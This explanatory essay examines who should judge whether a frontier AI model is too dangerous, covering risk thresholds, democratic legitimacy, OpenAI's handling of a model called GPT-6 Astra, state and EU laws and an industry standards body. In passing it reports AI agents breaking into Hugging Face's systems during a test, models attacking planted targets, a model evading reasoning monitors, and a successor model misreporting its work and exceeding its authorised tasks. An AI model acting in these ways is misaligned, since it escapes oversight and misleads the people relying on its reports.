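# Who should decide whether a powerful AI model is too dangerous: AI safety and democratic governance

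## Two questions: how dangerous is a model, and how much danger is acceptable

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Democratic governance is rule by bodies that answer to the people they govern, through elections, laws and public argument. Both are relevant because a small number of companies train AI models that may be able to cause large-scale harm, and someone has to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to build or release.

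The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A single general-purpose model can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the usual definition compares a model with the most advanced ones in existence, so the frontier shifts as models improve. The developers of these models are the companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

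Much of the debate concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of mass casualties, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control. A model could help people without specialist training to make a biological weapon. Several developers could not rule this out for models they released in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model could also find and exploit software flaws that nobody has yet repaired. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for this reason, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). And AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

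### Capability, harm and acceptance

Deciding whether a model is too dangerous involves three steps: estimating what it can do, estimating the harm that could follow, and deciding how much of that harm to accept. Established risk management keeps these steps separate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses how likely and how severe the harm would be, and then compares the results with the criteria. Public debate often merges these steps. For example, a company announces that a model passed its safety tests, and people conclude that the remaining danger is acceptable, although the tests may have measured only what the model can do.

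Research on biological risk shows that a model's high test score may not mean it gives people much practical help in the laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot virology experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top-performing virologists on this test. (Large language models, or LLMs, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2%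 of those who also had AI models, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and it covers only models available in summer 2025. Still, it is a reason not to infer real-world ability directly from a test score, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

Estimating harm requires knowledge of the world as well as of the model: who might want to misuse it, what else they would need, and what stands in their way. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Forecasting Research Institute). The median expert estimate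 was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a virology test. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when the experts assumed that developers would block jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) and that the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These precautions cut the estimated risk by about two-thirds, even though the AI's assumed capability was the same. The experts' individual estimates varied widely around these medians.

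*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates deaths as well as probabilities for attacks by lone individuals. Suppose AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the study equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

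Two people could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether to release the model. One might find a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic intolerable, while the other might accept it for the sake of medicines the model might help discover. Koessler and colleagues identify the trade-offs the decision-maker has to address: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and whether, when the estimates are uncertain, it is worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

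Among the rules for other industries that Koessler and colleagues discuss, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the activities, since one end comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances and the other from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. The value judgement is easier to see in a Dutch rule for nuclear power, which limits the yearly probability of an accident killing 10 × N people to 10⁻⁵/N². The limit is one in 100,000 for an accident killing ten people and one in 10 million for an accident killing a hundred, so an accident with ten times the toll must be a hundred times less likely. A regulator concerned only with the expected number of deaths would have divided by N. Dividing by N² adds a special aversion to large disasters,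 and people who care equally about every death, whatever the size of the accident, could reasonably object to it.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A decision-maker can base limits on what a model can do or on the harm it might cause. Koessler and colleagues drew this distinction for frontier AI in 2024. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs safeguards or cannot be released. A developer might commit, for example, to adding safeguards if a model can give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that the decision-maker will accept. In US aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might cap the increase in the chance that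 cybercriminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

The public knows how much danger remains under the aviation rule. Under the biological-weapon rule, people know when the developer will act, but not how likely an attack would be afterwards. Two capability thresholds that look equally strict, one for biology and one for hacking, may also leave people exposed to very different levels of risk. An advantage of capability thresholds is that testers can measure a model's abilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate the probability of a disaster with few precedents.

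For that reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend using both. The decision-maker first sets a limit on harm, then builds a risk model, which traces the path from an ability to the harm (in the biological case, from instructions through acquisition and release to deaths). The risk model helps identify the level of ability at which the harm would exceed the limit, and reaching that level triggers safeguards. Until estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform such decisions but not dictate them. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

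Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will manage these risks, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. One framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nevertheless gave it only 20% for defining its risk tolerance, in part because it does not link its capability thresholds to that definition of severe harm. The framework also sets no maximum probability for such harm, and a risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability. A developer that sets no limit still accepts some level of risk when it releases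 a model, but does not say how much.

A limit also needs a baseline. Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some existing level. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers choose different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each release only has to add little risk to what rivals' models already pose, total risk can rise year after year without any single release exceeding the limit.

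### Standing, legitimacy, delegation and insulation

Someone has to set the limit on acceptable danger, and that is a political problem. Standing is a rightful claim to take part in a decision. A person or body can have standing because of their expertise or because the result will affect them. People who live near a factory, for example, have standing in a dispute over it even if none of them is a chemist.

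Legitimacy gives people subject to a decision a reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. The losing side in a fair election has such a reason. *Democratising AI* (2023) also separates process from outcome: people need to accept that the process was fair and well considered, but need not agree that the best decision was made. Writers differ on whether acceptance is enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as recognition, meaning the audience's judgement that someone exercises power rightfully. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies a more demanding standard, which includes authorisation by a democratic process and public reasons for the decision. This difference affects what counts as evidence of legitimacy, because a survey can show whether people trust a company or an agency to decide, but not whether it deserves that trust.

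Delegation means that elected bodies hand a decision to an expert agency and set its goals and limits. Legislators who cannot judge a reactor design can still tell a nuclear regulator what it must protect, and can change its instructions later. Insulation keeps a decision out of reach of voters, their representatives or public comment. It can happen by design, as when a law shields an agency from ministers' orders, or by default, as when a company makes a decision that no law covers. The two can overlap, since a legislature may delegate a decision to insulate it from day-to-day politics. Such an agency differs from a company acting alone because elected representatives chose the arrangement and can revise it.

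### Two principles from democratic theory

One principle is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws this principle from the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas and applies it to AI systems that shape people's lives. According to *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), people can have this say through open consultation or representation, not only through a direct vote.

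The difficulty is working out who is affected and how much say they should get. Developers offer their models across the world, and a cyberattack or an epidemic can cause harm far from the country where a company trained the model, so no national electorate contains everyone at risk. The affected also include people who would lose out if a model were held back, such as patients waiting for a treatment. Their say could range from consultation to individual consent, which Koessler and colleagues list among the possible criteria for accepting a risk. Requiring consent works for a patient facing surgery, but if a model puts millions of people at risk, a single refusal would block it. Most versions of the principle therefore call for some form of representation instead.

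A second principle is that those who impose risk on others owe them a justification. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most people accept this within limits because they share in the benefits of transport and everyone must follow traffic rules. The benefits and risks of a frontier model are less evenly shared, because the developer collects the revenue while much of the possible harm falls on people who never used the product. The developer's profit gives those people no reason to accept the danger, but they might have one if the release also benefits them and the developer has reduced the risk as far as it reasonably can. Many industries use a similar rule, known as "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Under the standard in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*,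 reasons should also be ones that reasonable people with different outlooks could accept, and keeping decision criteria proprietary counts against legitimacy.

A decision can meet one principle without meeting the other. A developer could publish its full reasoning and still decide alone, and a referendum could give everyone a vote but still expose the outvoted minority to a danger that nobody had justified to them.

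### The candidates

Developers build and test the models and already make most release decisions. Independent experts from outside the companies could make the judgement. Elected governments could decide for themselves or delegate the task to an agency. Citizens chosen by lot to mirror the population could hear evidence, deliberate, and then decide or advise as a citizens' assembly. Before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) argued that leaving safety measures to the industry risked "ceding democratic sovereignty", and suggested that parliaments experiment with such assemblies.

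Different bodies can take different steps. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know most about what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and weak points in society, so a sound estimate of harm requires both. They judge that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much harm to accept, because the public suffers the harm from a mistake. This does not settle who should measure a given model against the limit, or whether regulators should consult the public before setting it.

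Some critics dispute the question itself, arguing that a debate about catastrophe reflects the concerns of a narrow group and draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks give less emphasis to harms such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. The term "frontier AI" is also disputed. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it promotes a particular view of the world.

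## Who decides today, followed through one release

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human guidance. The company judged both how dangerous Astra was and whether the remaining danger was acceptable, using rules it had written itself. Its public statements let readers follow the decisions step by step, but rarely name the person who made them.

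### The rules OpenAI had written

The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research, and sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

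A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find zero-day flaws (software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them) in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The framework gives no number for "many" and no definition of "hardened". OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance, but the final decision also depends on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

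The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board of directors can reverse the decision. According to OpenAI (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee, which the company announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases. Outside experts can test a model or give an opinion when OpenAI thinks a case warrants it, but the framework gives them no vote.

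### August 2026: a danger OpenAI could not rule out

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before from expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. The announcement gives no scores and does not identify the experts. It uses "we" throughout, so the public cannot tell whether the chief executive, the advisory group or someone else made the decision.

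Under the framework, OpenAI must respond to a Critical cyber model by halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version contained no Critical standard, only illustrative safeguards for the High level. In August OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. It told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

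Readers of the framework could disagree about whether this was the halt it called for. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, so the clause may not have applied. Or the new controls may have counted as the missing standard, so any work that met them could go ahead. A stricter reader could reply that the framework requires extra safeguards even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach the Critical level, and that a company should not write the standard and resume work under it in the same week. The framework names no outside body to settle the dispute.

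OpenAI went further on 18 August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. By then OpenAI was also dealing with a separate incident in which its AI agents, during a test of hacking ability, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

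The same announcement described a new monitoring system. When it raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitored work used about 20% more computing power as a result. The pauses and the monitoring took time and money, and the company presented them as its own decision.

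OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework, saying it needed a broader approach. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Two weeks after the promise, it applied the 2025 wording of the Critical threshold to Astra.

### September 2026: designation and release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, contained separate findings that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

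The evidence for the first finding is fairly detailed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

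These results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they are directly relevant to the abilities the threshold describes. The designation brought extra duties and delays, which gave the company a reason to avoid it, but it also advertised the model's power to potential customers.

The second finding was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Here OpenAI was deciding how much danger to accept, and the evidence is harder to interpret. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI has other protections, including automated filters and checks on high-risk accounts. *Path to Astra* does not estimate how likely severe harm remains with all these protections in place, or state the highest likelihood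 the company would accept. One critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had similarly objected that, for the High level, it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

OpenAI also had to consider attacks the model might launch without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

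The zero is encouraging, but a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, to expand on the limits of these results, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The original version had already reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misconduct. When testers told the model to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring is one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to justify the release, so this weakness affects that decision.

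OpenAI described Astra, released on 3 September, as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The main restriction was on advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI limited to a small group of testers. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI decided which uses to restrict and who could join the test group.

Outsiders did contribute evidence. In August OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It later reported that external testers had tried to jailbreak Astra, and that it had worked with the security company Gray Swan to test whether instructions hidden in web pages or documents could hijack the model. None of OpenAI's published rules required these testers to approve the release. OpenAI published the full system card only on the day of release, so independent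 researchers who relied on it could not comment before the decision. Under the laws described below, only the European Commission could have had the model taken off the market, and only within the European Union.

### The successor that OpenAI held back

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version. On 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on both points.

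The new version was better in some ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. A more persistent model is more useful, but it can also do more damage if it ignores the limits of its task. Jain said there is a "trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

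The two decisions show that OpenAI may release a model that it rates "Critical". It released one model that had crossed its highest cyber threshold because it trusted the safeguards and the model's conduct. It then held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of that model's conduct. The reports on Astra do not attribute the decision to a capability threshold or give a score that the model would have needed to reach.

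This is good evidence that a developer can refuse to release its own product at a commercial cost. OpenAI had planned to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and it announced the decision just before its annual conference for software developers. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after a series of incidents involving its agents, so this is weaker evidence that it would do the same with less scrutiny. Nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for setting the standard for release or deciding whether GPT-6.1 Astra met it.

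In November 2026 OpenAI published a fuller account of its approach, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It covers sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research, alignment tests for internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment once a model is public.

### How companies can change their own rules

Any developer that writes its own framework can also rewrite it. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and the chief executive decides, subject to the board. The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. Under the first version, a model would have been rated Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the solutions lay with society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that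 society must also respond but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking the danger.

If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, the framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less once a similar model is available elsewhere without them. But OpenAI itself assesses whether the conditions hold, and the least careful developer can influence the standards of the others.

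Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were sufficient. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it adopted a new version without this pledge. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

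A serious argument for such a change is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the public may face the same danger with less careful companies in the lead. However, a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. People who had relied on the original pledge could not hold Anthropic to it.

Revisions can also make the rules stricter, as OpenAI's additional controls in August 2026 did. Knowledge about these models changes quickly, so a framework that nobody could amend would soon be out of date. The objection is that the company controls the amendments and can relax a limit just when that limit starts to interfere with a product.

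### The Seoul commitments

This arrangement grew out of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), they undertook to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company could base its thresholds on what a model can do, on estimates of risk, on the safeguards in place or on the setting where people would use the model. The main constraint was that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached them.

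At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define their own thresholds before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors. But in June 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) stated that prominent AI companies had largely defined the existing risk thresholds.

Newman and colleagues gave the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, released in March 2025. Google reported that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and that later versions might reach the full threshold within months, and it began preparing safeguards. They welcomed the disclosure but were alarmed that Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do. OpenAI filled the same three roles with Astra. Newman and colleagues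 concluded that governments, academics and civil society should help set thresholds as well as check them.

### What the laws require

Legislators have since turned parts of these voluntary promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. California's SB 813 originally proposed a different system, in which private organisations would certify models. The table describes that bill as it stood in early 2025.

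| Law or proposal | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, in a framework it must publish | The state receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework | No. Fines reach $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, in a framework it must publish | A state office receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue | No. Fines reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
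| California, SB 813 (early 2025 version) | A private organisation, in a plan that the attorney general reviews | The same organisation | No. It could refuse or withdraw a certificate that helps the developer defend itself in court |
| EU AI Act | Legislators set the level of computing power that triggers the duties, but no maximum risk | The European Commission, which can demand information and evaluate models | Yes, within the EU. The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
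| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which defines its own risk tiers and what it will accept | The developer and, in many cases, outside evaluators. The Commission's AI Office receives their reports | Not under the code itself. Signatories promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria |

New York's legislature came closest to setting a limit itself. The RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided what was unreasonable. Before signing the bill, the governor negotiated amendments that replaced this prohibition with disclosure requirements much like California's.

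OpenAI's response shows how much the laws leave to the developer. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework required by the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The legal document sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Despite this difference, the two documents use nearly the same capability thresholds for cyber. The legal document's highest cyber tier repeats the framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, and the tier below it closely follows the High threshold.

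The law has had more effect on which dangers the company must consider. The EU code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories have to assess. OpenAI's legal document therefore includes it, a year after the company dropped persuasion from its own framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not set out the detailed tiers it uses for cyberattacks and weapons. European officials and the code's drafters could add manipulation to the list of risks, but the code left the company to decide how much manipulation would be too much.

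A similar gap affects OpenAI's promise to halt further development of a Critical model. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek penalties when a developer breaks the framework it has published under the law. For OpenAI that is the governance framework, under which the company will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds what the company itself judges acceptable. The promise to halt development appears only in the Preparedness Framework. Breaking it might still have legal consequences, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, a penalty would come after the event, and OpenAI could amend either document beforehand. If it materially changes the governance framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval.

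The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it could have acted against Astra from the day of release. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Act does not require developers to get a licence before release, so the Commission would usually be acting on a model that people were already using. An order to withdraw Astra from Europe would also have left it available to users elsewhere, including anyone planning to attack a European target.

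## The view that developers should decide

Developers make most release decisions today because few laws give that power to anyone else. Some people think this is the right arrangement, citing what developers know, how fast they can act, and what could go wrong if a public body took over.

A developer's staff train the model, see how its behaviour changes during training and can test it with its safeguards off. A public agency would have to compete with developers to hire people who can do the same work. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People in the industry doubt that it has the expertise and money to examine the most complex systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They have an interest in saying so, and a government could fix the problem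 by spending more.

Developers can also act within hours. OpenAI concluded one night in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and announced restrictions the next day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The hobbits in his story are trying to rouse Treebeard, which suggests speeding up political institutions rather than replacing them. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026 and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The need for speed is a good reason to leave emergency control with the people running the system, but a weaker reason to leave them the release decision, since OpenAI took almost four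 weeks to get from its first warning about Astra to the release.

A single public regulator could also make a mistake that affects everyone. Suppose five companies have similar models and judge them independently, each with a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If the models are safe, the chance that all five companies hold them back is one in 100,000, compared with one in ten for a single regulator with the same error rate. But if the models are dangerous, the chance that at least one company releases its model is 41%, compared with a 10% chance that the regulator allows a release. Separate decisions therefore reduce the risk of needless delay but increase the risk of a dangerous release, so whether they are better depends on how the harm from such a release compares with the benefits lost to delay.

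A recent dispute supports the fear that a government would misuse the power. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. An administration that could also block a model's release would have had far more leverage. Some supporters of regulation share this concern. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive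 news site, calls for federal licensing of AI developers but says that no administration should use a licence to extract military access.

### Each company answers for itself

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products, and that no public or private body should govern AI, ETV Bharat reports. Zuckerberg believes developers have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve.

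Developers do have these incentives. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, finances and operating results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

But a company's incentive to be careful extends only to the losses it would bear itself. In the same prospectus, Nolan reports, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. If the damage exceeded everything a company owned, the company would go bankrupt, its shareholders would lose at most what they had invested, and the victims would bear the rest. The Common Dreams article argues that the state limits shareholders' losses on the assumption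 that someone can compensate victims afterwards. Because nobody could do so after a catastrophe, the article concludes that only rules applied in advance will work.

A careful company can also be harmed by other companies' mistakes. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any developer's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation. This gives even a self-interested developer a reason to want common rules.

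### Common rules and the Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States back a standards body to test the most powerful systems before their public release. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds and runs to set and enforce rules for its members. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need to attract leading technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

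OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. They had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order that would have supported it stalled. In late September the body was still a plan, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

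The authority would turn the three companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies were also considering whether it should assess models itself. ETV Bharat reports that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, to be chief executive, and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, as a candidate. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the authority would set standards for reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had set out what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

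FINRA resembles Hassabis's July proposal more than the September plan. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Federal law also requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that it expels loses most of its business. By contrast, a developer that disliked the Standards Authority's rules could stay out, and Zuckerberg's position suggests that Meta might. The companies could also weaken a standard without asking any public official.

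A voluntary body could still improve on the present arrangement, in which each developer chooses its own thresholds and baseline for measuring added risk. Common tests would let outsiders compare models, and would be more useful for judging a release than the general principles that developers tend to endorse. In late 2026, for example, representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia attended the launch of ten principles for responsible AI, which followed a meeting convened by King Charles III. One principle, reported in WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, is that humans must always control the technology. Almost everyone can agree with that, but a tester can't use it to check whether a particular model complies.

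### What developers say about their own authority

Several developers now say that companies should not make these decisions alone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a blueprint for US federal law, says that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms" and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances.

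OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and computing power, developers would also have to let it test their most capable models and safeguards before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision on release and publish CAISI's findings with its response.

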